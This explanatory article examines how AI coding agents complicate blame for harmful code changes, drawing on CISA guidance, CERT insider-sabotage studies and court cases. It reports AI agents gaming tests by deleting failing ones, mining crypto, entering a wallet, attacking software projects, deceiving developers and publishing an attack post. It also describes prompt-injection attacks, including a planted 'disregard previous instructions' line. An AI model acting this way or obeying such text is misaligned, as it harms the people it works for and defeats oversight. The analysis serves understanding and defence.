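# AI coding agents, insider threats and the assignment of blame

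## What changes when an employee's code is written by an AI agent?

An insider threat is the risk that a person with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access to harm it, on purpose or not. Programmers are insiders with unusual reach because the code they submit runs on their employer's systems and often on its customers'. For most of the history of software, employees typed the code they submitted, or at least pasted it in by hand. Now they can instruct a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and submits changes. At some large companies, these agents produce most of the new code. A harmful change made by an agent can do the same damage whether the employee who submitted it wanted the damage, did not bother to look, or had little chance of noticing.

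### Malicious, careless and deceived insiders

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider very broadly, as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes a repair person with a badge. For harmful code, it is enough to define an insider more narrowly, as a current or former employee or contractor who has or had authorised access to the organisation's systems.

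CISA classifies insider threats mainly by the person's intent. A malicious insider acts for personal gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion or a dismissal. This category includes sabotage, which long predates AI. Sabotage is deliberate harm to an organisation's systems, data or operations, and one of CISA's examples is deleting code to stop normal work. A careless insider, whom CISA calls "negligent", generally knows the rules but ignores them, for instance by putting off security updates. A deceived insider causes harm because an outsider tricked them. CISA has no separate category for deception and counts opening an infected attachment as an accident. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security field, also treats phishing as a kind of unintentional insider threat.

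These categories assume that the person acted directly, and official guidance does not yet cover cases where an AI agent acted on the person's behalf. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026, but the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, not its wider role in insider incidents.

### How much code agents write

Earlier AI tools for programmers suggested the next few lines while a person typed, whereas an agent takes on a whole task. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, draws this contrast, noting that tools such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex can turn a written description of a task into a complete pull request. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a codebase, and another person usually reviews it before the merge. A commit is a recorded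 change to the codebase, with a named author, a date and a message.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures on AI-written code. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter count and reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into production code, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that its system for attributing lines has gaps, and that the lines not credited to Claude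 include auto-generated code that no human typed. So even a company that builds the agent and can watch its own engineers use it cannot always tell who or what produced a given line.

The amount of code has grown along with the agents' share. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the prospectus puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The jump between quarters may partly reflect a change in counting method, but by either figure an engineer is now answerable for far more code than anyone could have typed.

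The AI-generated share of Google's new code has also grown, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. In February 2026, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, put the share written specifically by coding agents at about 50%, Computer Weekly reported. Both times, the company added that its engineers review the output.

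There is less evidence from outside the big firms. *Agentic Much?* covered 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of them had adopted coding agents, which were then only months old. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found adoption more than twice as high in a newer sample. These figures are shares of projects with some sign of an agent, not shares of code, so they can't be compared directly with the company figures. They are probably also too low, because both studies depend on traces that agents leave, such as a co-author credit on a commit, and the newer study found strong signs that it missed some agent use.

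At a company where agents write nine-tenths of the code, "the AI wrote it" is true of nearly every change, harmful or harmless, so an investigator can learn almost nothing about who is to blame from that fact alone.

### The path of one change

Suppose a retailer's software sometimes pays a refund twice, and an employee describes the fault to a coding agent and asks for a repair. So far only a human has acted, under her own login. Her request is saved in the session transcript, which records what a person told an agent and what the agent did.

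How useful that transcript will be later depends on the product and where the agent runs. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes logs for GitHub's own agent, Copilot, that show its internal reasoning and the tools it used. For sessions in GitHub's cloud, everyone with access to the project can see the log by default, and users can archive a session but not delete it. Sessions on an employee's own machine are private by default and can disappear. An employer that expects to rely on transcripts has to arrange to keep them.

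The agent now reads the code that handles refunds, and quite possibly the customer's bug report, the documentation and some error messages. It edits files, installs packages and runs tests, usually with the employee's credentials if it runs on her computer. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns that many developers switch on auto-accept, which lets the agent use their full access without asking permission. Gumbley and Ryan note in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that programmers need elevated privileges to do their jobs, so an assistant under an attacker's influence can move from the local machine toward the production systems that customers use. Those systems' logs would record the agent's actions under the employee's account.

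GitHub Copilot's cloud version works under tighter limits. According to *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, by GitHub's owner Microsoft, it can push code only to branches (lines of work separate from the main codebase) whose names begin with "copilot/". It also ignores comments from anyone without write permission on the project.

Once the repair seems to work, the agent makes a commit. If the agent is running on the employee's computer, the commit normally carries her name and may also credit the tool. Commits by Copilot's cloud agent instead list Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as the co-author. GitHub signs these commits, and since March 2026 each has also included a link to the agent's session log. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) presented this change as a help for reviewers and auditors.

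The commit then goes into a pull request, where automated workflows build the software and run its tests. If the code came from Copilot's cloud agent, a person must approve the workflows before they run. A project's administrators can turn off this requirement, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the project or reach its stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

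A colleague then reviews the change under his own account. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in projects that require approvals, an employee's approval of a pull request she asked Copilot to create does not count toward the required number, so someone else must approve it. Without this rule, she could ask Copilot for a change and then approve it as though someone else had written it. The pull request records the reviewer's name, his comments and the time of his approval, but not how closely he read the change.

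Agents routinely change files they weren't asked to change, and a colleague reviewing a fix for a refund problem will tend to look at the refund code and miss the other changes. OWASP calls this the most common failure of review in agentic coding. The volume of code also makes review harder. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code, and it now has a second AI system read every proposed change before it can merge. When the company tested this system on its own past changes, it flagged about one in three of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the claude.ai website, which is a real gain but means it missed most of them.

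Once the pull request is approved, someone merges it, and the retailer's deployment system builds and releases the new version. This stage typically runs on the organisation's own credentials, and its log records which version was released, when, and what triggered the release. By now the employee's request has passed through her login, possibly the agent's account, a colleague's account and the deployment system.

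### Who wrote this?

The name on a commit was a fair guide to who made a change when employees typed their code by hand. If an agent is involved, there are four separate questions: who asked for the change, who or what generated it, whose account submitted it, and who approved it. The answers depend on the set-up.

| | Employee types the code | Agent on the employee's computer | Copilot's cloud agent |
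|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Employee, or whoever assigned the work | Employee | Employee, as co-author |
| Who or what generated it | Employee | The model | The model, as author |
| Whose account submitted it | Employee's | Usually the employee's | Copilot's |
| Who approved it | Usually a colleague | Usually a colleague | A colleague, where the project requires approval |

Even the companies that sell agents have wavered over which name to show. GitHub can generate release notes, which list what is new in a version of some software. For a time, these notes credited the cloud agent's work to Copilot alone. In June, GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) announced that they would now name the person who made the request, "with" Copilot. GitHub described this as recognition for the developer, but the same line would also identify her as the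 requester if the change did harm.

OWASP holds that every AI-generated change should have a human owner, and that a developer who says "the AI wrote it" is still responsible for it. This is a sensible working rule, because somebody has to answer for the code and repair it. But the rule doesn't establish whether the owner intended the harm or could have foreseen it, and an employer needs to know that too when deciding between a bug fix, a reprimand and a call to the police.

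### Four sources of a harmful change

If the refund repair goes live and the system begins to leak customers' payment details, the employee may have caused the leak deliberately, by asking the agent for it or by noticing it and submitting the change anyway. Or she may have been careless and accepted the agent's work without reading it. Gumbley and Ryan describe "approval fatigue", in which developers who face a rapid flow of generated code come to trust it without checking.

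The model may simply have made an error. OWASP lists many such errors. Agents recommend old versions of packages with known security holes, because those versions were current when the model's training data was collected. They also make failing test suites pass by deleting the failing tests or rewriting them to accept the faulty behaviour. An employee who sees every test pass may reasonably think the code is sound.

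Or an outsider may have planted instructions for the model, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. It works because an agent can treat any text it reads as an instruction. For example, an attacker hides a command in a bug report, an employee asks the agent to fix the bug, and the agent carries out the command when it reads the report. The command can also be hidden in documentation, a web page or an error message, sometimes in text that the software can read but people cannot see. An attack lasts longer if it alters a rules file, which contains standing instructions that an agent loads at the start of every session. The change then influences all the code the agent writes afterwards, including code for employees who have never opened the file.

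Intent and carelessness fit easily into CISA's categories. Hidden instructions resemble the case of the deceived insider, but they act on the model, and the employee may never see them, as she would an infected attachment that she opened. Model error doesn't fit any category well. The nearest is "accident", but CISA's accidents are slips by a person, such as mistyping an email address, and here the person may not have made one.

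A security problem can have more than one source. AI tools sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and attackers watch for the invented names and publish malicious packages under them. If an employee installs one without checking, a single line of code involves the model's error, an outsider's attack and the employee's carelessness. A malicious employee could in principle have added the same line on purpose.

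Some people in the security industry now count AI agents themselves as a kind of insider, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes. Whether a model might pursue aims of its own is a serious question, but it is separate from deniability and misplaced blame, which concern the people who use agents. Here, "model error" means a mistake the model makes in carrying out a task, with no purpose behind it.

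## What do past cases of insider sabotage show?

Insider sabotage cases from before coding agents existed show what drove the saboteurs and how they tried to escape blame, although nearly all of them involve people who got caught. The most detailed early collection came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in the United States between 1996 and 2002.

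### Forty-nine cases

The researchers found their cases through news archives, court databases and Secret Service investigations. Each incident had to involve an organisation in a critical sector, such as banking, telecommunications or government, and an insider whose main aim was to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. They excluded theft and fraud for profit. They traced each incident back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, using investigative reports, court records and interviews. They interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police and prosecutors' agencies, but only one of the saboteurs.

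Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. A specific event, most often the loss of a job, set off 92% of the attacks. And 80% of the insiders had already worried someone with their behaviour, for instance by arguing with colleagues or not turning up for work.

In 61% of cases the insider used only simple methods, such as ordinary system commands, and the attacks usually altered or deleted data. Technical staff made up 86% of the insiders, but only 21% were programmers. More than half (59%) had already left the organisation, and only 43% still had authorised access to its systems.

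This limits what the study can show about deniability. A dismissed administrator who breaks in and wipes a server can't say that a coding agent made a mistake in his work, because he no longer works there. Only someone who still has access and whose job includes changing code or running commands can use that excuse. The study includes fairly few such people, so it is a better guide to how angry ex-employees behave than to what a programmer with an agent might do.

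### Using someone else's name

Of the insiders, 33% attacked with another person's username and password, and 30% used their own. Others used shared accounts or accounts they had secretly created. Most of the insiders (76%) tried to hide their identity, their actions or both.

System logs helped identify 70% of the insiders, and records of who had connected from outside were the most useful. Investigators also relied on network addresses and phone records. A username helped identify the insider in 24% of cases, but Keeney and colleagues warn that a username needs corroboration, because an intruder may be trying to frame the account's owner.

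One insider framed his supervisor for a network failure. He diagnosed the fault and got the system running again fairly quickly. Meanwhile, he planted a logic bomb, which is harmful code that lies dormant until a set time or event, and forged a log entry to show that his supervisor had downloaded it. The bomb never went off, and he needed it only as evidence against the supervisor.

Another man created remote-access accounts for his supervisor, the chief financial officer and the vice president of sales without telling them. After he lost his job, he used those accounts to get back into the company's systems and attack them. Anyone who relied on the logs alone would have suspected three innocent people.

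In the case that comes closest to blaming an AI, a well-respected employee sabotaged the servers on which his company tested his project, partly by cutting cables. He was proud of his reputation and wanted to hide that he was missing his deadlines. The breakdowns let him explain the delay without blaming himself or anyone else.

Insiders were blaming colleagues or equipment for their sabotage long before AI. But this used to take extra steps, such as stealing a password, forging a log or breaking a machine, and each one could expose them. Someone who blames a coding agent only needs the agent to have been involved in the change, which is now routine at many companies.

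### Sabotage in the code itself

CERT kept collecting insider cases of all kinds and had more than 200 by 2008. *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) found that the insider had used programming techniques in only 15 of them. Only two of those 15 insiders were programmers. Five were system administrators, and the rest included two students and a salesman. Ten acted out of revenge and four for money. The share acting out of revenge was lower than in the 2005 study, partly because that study left out insiders whose main motive was financial.

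The small number of known cases of programmers sabotaging code may mean that such sabotage is rare, but it may also be hard to recognise, as some of the 15 cases suggest.

In one case, a programmer added two lines to his employer's main product, which handled communication between networks. He checked in the change from his boss's computer, under his boss's username, so the project's history listed his boss as the author. Five months after the programmer voluntarily left the company, the code began inserting the letter "i" into the data at random, which disrupted customers' services. Random stray characters look like an ordinary bug, and the person there was most reason to suspect had already left.

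An IT department manager at a state agency made an even smaller change, disabling a single line of code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores. The line had notified the security office whenever someone used a particular function. Without it, he could alter information in the system unnoticed, and he ran a fraud for more than two years.

Taken alone, the manager's edit could be mistaken for something left over from testing. Today it could also be mistaken for a coding agent's error, since agents sometimes remove a check because it blocks a task. The edit looked deliberate because the manager profited from the fraud that followed. A saboteur who wanted only to cause damage would leave no such financial evidence.

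In a third case, the sabotage failed largely by luck. A system administrator who feared layoffs planted code that would wipe critical data from more than 70 servers on his next birthday. He kept his job but left the code in place. A programming error stopped it from running, and he allegedly fixed the error and reset the code for the following birthday. A few months before that date, another administrator found the code by chance while investigating a system error.

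Cappelli and colleagues concluded that controls on changes might have exposed the tampering in all 15 cases before it did harm. Some of the organisations recorded changes to important software, but they either let people release changes without a second person's approval or never checked the records for unauthorised changes.

### How a grievance escalates

CERT's researchers also tried to explain how an employee becomes a saboteur. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) describes their model, MERIT (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat). It uses system dynamics, a method for modelling problems in which effects feed back into their causes. The researchers built the model from the 30 of the 49 sabotage cases whose files held enough information.

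In the model, an employee first gets used to unrestricted use of the network, and he expects still more if managers keep giving him what he wants. How fast his expectations grow depends partly on his personality and history. He becomes disgruntled when he loses the freedom or doesn't get the recognition he has come to expect. For example, a new supervisor may enforce rules that nobody had enforced before, or a colleague may get the promotion he expected.

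The first signs of insider sabotage are usually social, such as quarrels, absences or a sudden drop in the quality of the insider's work. The employer may respond with a reprimand or by restricting the insider's access. This sometimes works, but in other cases it deepens the grievance, which leads to worse behaviour and more punishment.

If the grievance keeps growing, the insider starts to prepare. He may create secret accounts, install tools he should not have or neglect the backups. Each hidden way into the system makes his next steps harder to detect, which may embolden a cautious person to go further. An impulsive person, or one who doesn't care whether he gets caught, may use whatever access he has.

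Managers can make the problem worse through what Moore and colleagues call the "trust trap". They trust their staff, so they monitor less and find fewer warning signs. They take this to mean the risk is low and trust their staff even more. In many cases a dismissal or demotion was the final trigger, and by then the insider already had what he needed for an attack.

The researchers invented a company called iAssemble for training. Its first system administrator, Ian, has controlled its computers for four years when the company grows and gives the new post of lead administrator to someone else. Ian becomes disruptive, and after some months iAssemble fires him. On his last day he plants a logic bomb through the account of a colleague he once shared passwords with, and a week later it deletes the programs the company depends on.

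The model is based on 30 insiders, all of whom had unmet expectations and some personal predisposition to sabotage. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of them, and 87% had made technical preparations that their employers missed.

But the researchers knew how each case had ended when they looked for warning signs, and they had no comparison group of employees who never attacked anyone. Their definition of a predisposition was also so broad, ranging from addiction and past arrests to poor hygiene and misuse of travel expenses, that many harmless colleagues would meet it. Moore and colleagues caution that findings from such case comparisons cannot be generalised with any confidence. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper from the same project, calls its models descriptive and asks for better data on base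 rates, meaning how often the risk factors occur compared with actual attacks.

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, one of whom is a saboteur who once quarrelled with a manager or had a formal warning. If 5% of the honest employees have a similar history, that is about 500 people. If one of them submits an agent's faulty code and it brings down a system, the old quarrel or warning will look like a motive. It is a reason to investigate further, but weak evidence that the person meant harm, because so many honest employees have the same history.

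### Three later cases

The case of Davis Lu, a software developer in the United States, fits the model closely. His employer was the power management company Eaton, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and written a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company removed him from its directory of accounts.

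The kill switch activated on September 9, 2019, and affected thousands of users around the world. One official account says the company dismissed Lu that day. The other, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, says the company placed him on leave, which fits better with both accounts' statement that he worked there until October. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

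Lu had named the kill switch with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Investigators also found that he had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. Blaming an AI agent would have helped him explain only the crashes. They came from endless loops, a common programming error that he might have blamed on an agent if one had written them. The kill switch is much harder to explain away, whether he or an agent wrote it, because no ordinary task would call for code that depended on one man's account.

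The second case remains an accusation. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, alleged that an intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt the training of AI models. The company attributed the alleged tampering to his dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, according to an internal memo described in Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued. Mo and Goh (2024) note that it is unusual to sue an intern, and for such a large sum. They report that the company called rumours of multimillion-dollar losses "seriously exaggerated".

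The intern's repeated denials of involvement prompted the lawsuit, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A company insider said in Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) that the intern had blamed another intern for interfering with the code and had reported the alleged defamation to the police. These reports predate any ruling. If ByteDance is right, a saboteur tried to blame a colleague, and if the intern is right, the company blamed the wrong person. The grievance doesn't establish who was responsible, since any number of interns might have wanted more computing power.

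The main dispute in a Beijing case that ended in June 2026 was whether the damage was an accident. An algorithm engineer ran a single line of code that took 17 hours to delete 89 terabytes of his employer's AI models and training data. He did it to free up space for private work, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026). He insisted that he had deleted the data by mistake. But prosecutors used chats from his phone and other evidence to show that he had long used the company's resources for outside jobs and that the deletion was deliberate, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

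Neither report mentions a grudge. He apparently wanted the storage space that his employer's data was taking up. A company that watched only for the angry employee described in the MERIT model could easily have missed him. He also didn't need AI to claim an accident, though a coding agent would have made the claim easier to believe.

### The saboteurs nobody caught

A case enters a collection like CERT's only if someone notices the harm, realises it was deliberate and traces it to a person, and the organisation then reports it or the press finds out. A case can be missed at any of these stages, and those involving careful offenders are the most likely to be missed.

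Known cases of insider sabotage favour conspicuous attacks, because subtle ones are less likely to be detected. In Keeney and colleagues' study, most incidents were discovered because something in the system looked wrong or stopped working, and people outside the security staff, including customers, were the first to notice 71% of them. A change that only made a product slower or less reliable might have been mistaken for a bug. Even when organisations suspect an insider, they may keep quiet because the damage is small, the evidence is weak or they fear bad publicity.

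One man in the study would probably never have been caught, and so would not have been included, if he had stopped after his first attack. After losing his job shortly before Christmas, he used a former colleague's login to deface his old employer's website and send its customers their own passwords. The company investigated but failed to identify him. Six weeks later he attacked again, and this time the investigation led to him.

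Surveys don't solve this problem, because respondents can report only what they have noticed. In a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives by the Secret Service, CERT and *CSO Magazine*, only 70% could tell whether insiders or outsiders were behind the electronic crimes they reported on. Surveys by security vendors call for extra caution, since vendors gain if the threat looks large.

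The study's figure for system logs is easy to misread for the same reason. Logs helped to identify 70% of the insiders in the study, but the study includes only insiders who were identified. If an equal number escaped identification, logs helped to catch only 35% of the total, and nobody knows how many did escape. The finding that 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges is also easy to misread, because the researchers looked for cases partly in court records, which made a high rate of prosecution almost certain.

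Selection also affects the finding most relevant to AI excuses. Keeney and colleagues report that 85% of the insiders had not considered how severe the consequences of their actions could be. Someone who acts in a rage, without thinking about getting caught, has little reason to prepare an excuse. Being able to blame an AI agent would therefore not make him more likely to attack, though he might still blame it afterwards.

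That is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers spoke to only one of the insiders, so their evidence of what the others had considered came mostly from case files and other people's accounts. Also, 76% of the insiders had tried to hide their identity or their actions. If the two percentages cover roughly the same cases, at least 61% of the insiders both hid something and gave no thought to how severe the consequences could be. People can badly want to avoid getting caught without working out what would happen if they were, and a ready-made excuse could still appeal to them.

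Employees who weigh the consequences are probably rarer among convicted saboteurs than among people who consider sabotage, because some plan well enough to avoid being caught and others decide that the risk is too great. Collections of past cases leave out people deterred by fear of punishment, so they cannot show how many of them would commit sabotage if blaming an AI agent made punishment less likely.

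## In what ways can an employee blame the AI for a harmful change?

An employee who blames an AI agent for a harmful change may be denying that she wrote it, knew about it, intended the harm, or controlled what the agent did. People tend to confuse these denials, and an accused employee may switch from one to another as evidence emerges. For example, a session transcript can prove that the model wrote a line without showing whether the employee read it before submitting it.

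| Excuse | What it denies | What makes it believable | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model wrote it" | Authorship | Agents write most of the code at some companies | A request from the employee for the harmful part, or an edit she made after the agent had finished |
| "I did not notice it" | Knowledge | Generated code often has flaws, and reviewers miss them too | Signs that she knew, such as a question about the line or later use of it |
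| "Someone else's text misled the agent" | Intent | Outsiders do attack coding agents this way | A full record of what the agent read with no such text in it, or proof that she planted the text |
| "The agent acted on its own" | Control | Agents have taken unauthorised actions in tests and in real use | An instruction or approval from her |

### "The model wrote it"

An employee who asked an agent for something harmful could truthfully say that the model wrote it. This excuse matters most when the harmful part of a change is unrelated to the task, because either the model produced it unprompted or somebody added it.

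Java Backend Technology's *When AI Becomes the Suspect* reports a theft from a cryptocurrency company, in which money went to a wallet whose address was hard-coded in the company's source code. Code review had missed the line, and the employee who submitted the code denied adding it and blamed the AI. A team led by Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, thought sabotage by a person was more likely, because in their experience an AI seldom outputs keys or passwords.

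The evidence for this case is very thin. The account is a blog's second-hand version of a post on Twitter, with no date and no name for the company or the employee. It puts the loss at "hundreds of thousands" of USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in one place and at "dozens of thousands" in another. It omits what the employee had asked the AI to do and how the investigation ended. At most, it shows that someone tried the excuse and that a security expert didn't believe it.

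Yu's reasoning, at least as the blog reports it, isn't very strong either. A wallet address is neither a key nor a password, and models do sometimes produce code that serves a thief. Yu himself had publicised an example in November 2024, which *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) describes. A man asked ChatGPT for a program to trade cryptocurrency automatically. The code did what he wanted, but it also sent his private key, the secret that controls a wallet, to a phishing site. A thief emptied the wallet within half an hour, and the man lost $2,500. Yu attributed this to "AI poisoning", meaning that the model had probably learned from material in which someone had planted malicious code.

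Nobody has proved that explanation, but blaming the model was plausible. The man was the victim and gained nothing. He published a screenshot of the code ChatGPT had given him. He also traced the money to a wallet that was probably the thief's. It had taken in more than $100,000, so there were probably other victims.

The same kind of evidence could have helped settle the company's case. If the wallet address had already appeared in public code or in other thefts, the model could have learned it in training. If the address did not exist when the training data was collected, the model can't have learned it that way, so it must have come from the employee, from an outsider whose text the agent read during the session, or from someone else with access to the code.

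### "I did not notice it"

An employee who claims to have missed the harmful line admits some carelessness to escape a much worse charge. This is probably the hardest of the four excuses to refute, because the evidence is usually the same whether the employee read the line or missed it.

Blaming the AI is also believable, because generated code often contains security flaws. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models programming tasks that had both a safe and an unsafe solution, and 45% of the results contained a known type of flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. One agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure.

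The second figure overstates the risk in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities were presumably honest mistakes. Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, so current rates may be quite different.

Professional reviewers miss flaws too, even with AI to help them. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the built-in software of its Coldcard devices, which store bitcoin. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), the tools missed a critical flaw in how components interacted, and attackers stole over $100 million. An employee could reasonably miss a flaw like that, since each component may look fine by itself. She would find it harder to explain missing a stranger's wallet address in a short change,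 although the reviewers at the crypto company apparently missed one.

Sometimes the damage comes from what the agent does while it works, so there is no harmful line for the employee to notice. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review, then read through the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. In a log that recorded only the employee's account, this could easily look like an insider collecting passwords.

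To refute the excuse, an employer needs evidence of what the employee knew. She may have asked the agent about the line, told it to leave the line alone, or exploited the weakness later, as the IT manager at the state agency did after he disabled a security alert. If she did none of these things, her employer may be able to prove only that she was careless.

### "Someone else's text misled the agent"

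An employee can claim that an outsider manipulated the AI into making the harmful change. Real attacks make this excuse much more believable. *Beyond source code*, by Google security researchers Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), describes an instruction file for AI agents with orders to send out passwords and other secrets under the pretext of maintenance, and not to mention this to the user. The file had circulated for nearly two months without any security product flagging it.

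Google also found that suspected North Korean hackers had broken into several cryptocurrency organisations and changed Claude Code's settings so that it downloaded a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*. The makers of agents are vulnerable as well. The programmer Simon Willison describes how the makers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI workflow to sort bug reports. Text in a report could trick the workflow, the makers were slow to deal with a warning about this, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of Cline.

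Strangers planted the text in those attacks, but in May 2026 it came from the legitimate maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs. Johannes Link, who opposes generative AI on ethical grounds, released a version that printed, during every test run, an instruction to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The software erased this instruction from the screen of anyone watching in a terminal, but it remained in the captured output that coding agents read (Nesbitt, 2026, *protestware for coding agents*).

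Link and his critics disagree about whether the change was hidden and who would have been to blame for any damage. Link writes in *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026) that the change was public from the start, that the release notes warned against using the library with agents, and that he erased the line because he didn't want to look at it. He adds that he never expected the instruction to work, since agents should detect something so crude, and that there is no evidence it ever did. According to dev.ua's *The developer was so fed up with the vibecoders*, Ramon Batlle, a Java developer who used the library, objected that any loss would fall on the human whose work the agent deleted. Claude had recognised the instruction and refused to follow it, but Batlle worried about less secure agents. The security company Snyk reports that Link later released a version with softer wording and made hiding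 the line optional.

If a less careful agent had obeyed, the employee running it would have lost a set of tests, under her own account, after only updating a library. She would have had a good excuse, and a saved copy of the test output would have supported it. As Nesbitt points out, the right person had released the library through the normal process, so checking where it came from would not have helped her, and an investigator who looked only for tampering would have found none.

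An employee's claim that hostile text misled the agent is easiest to test when someone has kept a copy of everything the agent read. A web page or bug report can change after the event, so the absence of hostile text today proves little. Finding hostile text doesn't necessarily clear the employee either, because she may have written it herself or known about it when she gave it to the agent.

### "The agent acted on its own"

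An employee's claim that the AI made a harmful change on its own is more believable than it was a few years ago, because agents have since done things nobody asked for. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (Axios, 2026) reports that an Alibaba-affiliated team found an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a research model at OpenAI got into someone's cryptocurrency wallet because it couldn't find the test funds it needed to finish an assignment. Its reasoning covered the ethical problem before it went ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, with its cybersecurity filters off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026)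 reports that the model attacked software projects without permission and invented identities to deceive developers.

These were tests or training runs, in which researchers could review what the agent had done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, also covers real use. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively. But no agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

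METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests. The other 26 came from companies and include only what a company noticed and was willing to share, a weakness they have in common with collections of insider cases. Still, the catalogue suggests that an agent acting alone will normally leave a record showing that it did. An employee who blames the agent is in a fairly good position if she can produce the transcript, but not if she deleted it. An honest employee may also have lost the transcript because the software doesn't keep transcripts for long.

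The most closely argued dispute about an agent's independence began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that was clearly AI-generated. Willison (2026) reports that the account behind it replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh's analysis, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the operator's statement. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have sent the agent only messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". (The denial also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not".)

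Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had written the post without direction. The pull request, the attack and a later apology fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent had produced long, researched posts faster than a person could, in a style quite unlike the operator's. He gave 20% to the possibility that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. He also noted reasons to doubt the operator's story: nobody could verify it, no logs were available beyond the activity on GitHub, and the operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) objected that, without the prompt, nobody can know that the agent was autonomous.

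Even if Shambaugh's 75% is right, the operator doesn't escape blame. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. Shambaugh was unsure how much of the file came from the operator and how much from the agent, but the operator had chosen to let the agent run with almost no supervision. An employee who turns off her agent's requests for permission has made a similar choice. She can say that she didn't control a particular action, but she gave up that control voluntarily.

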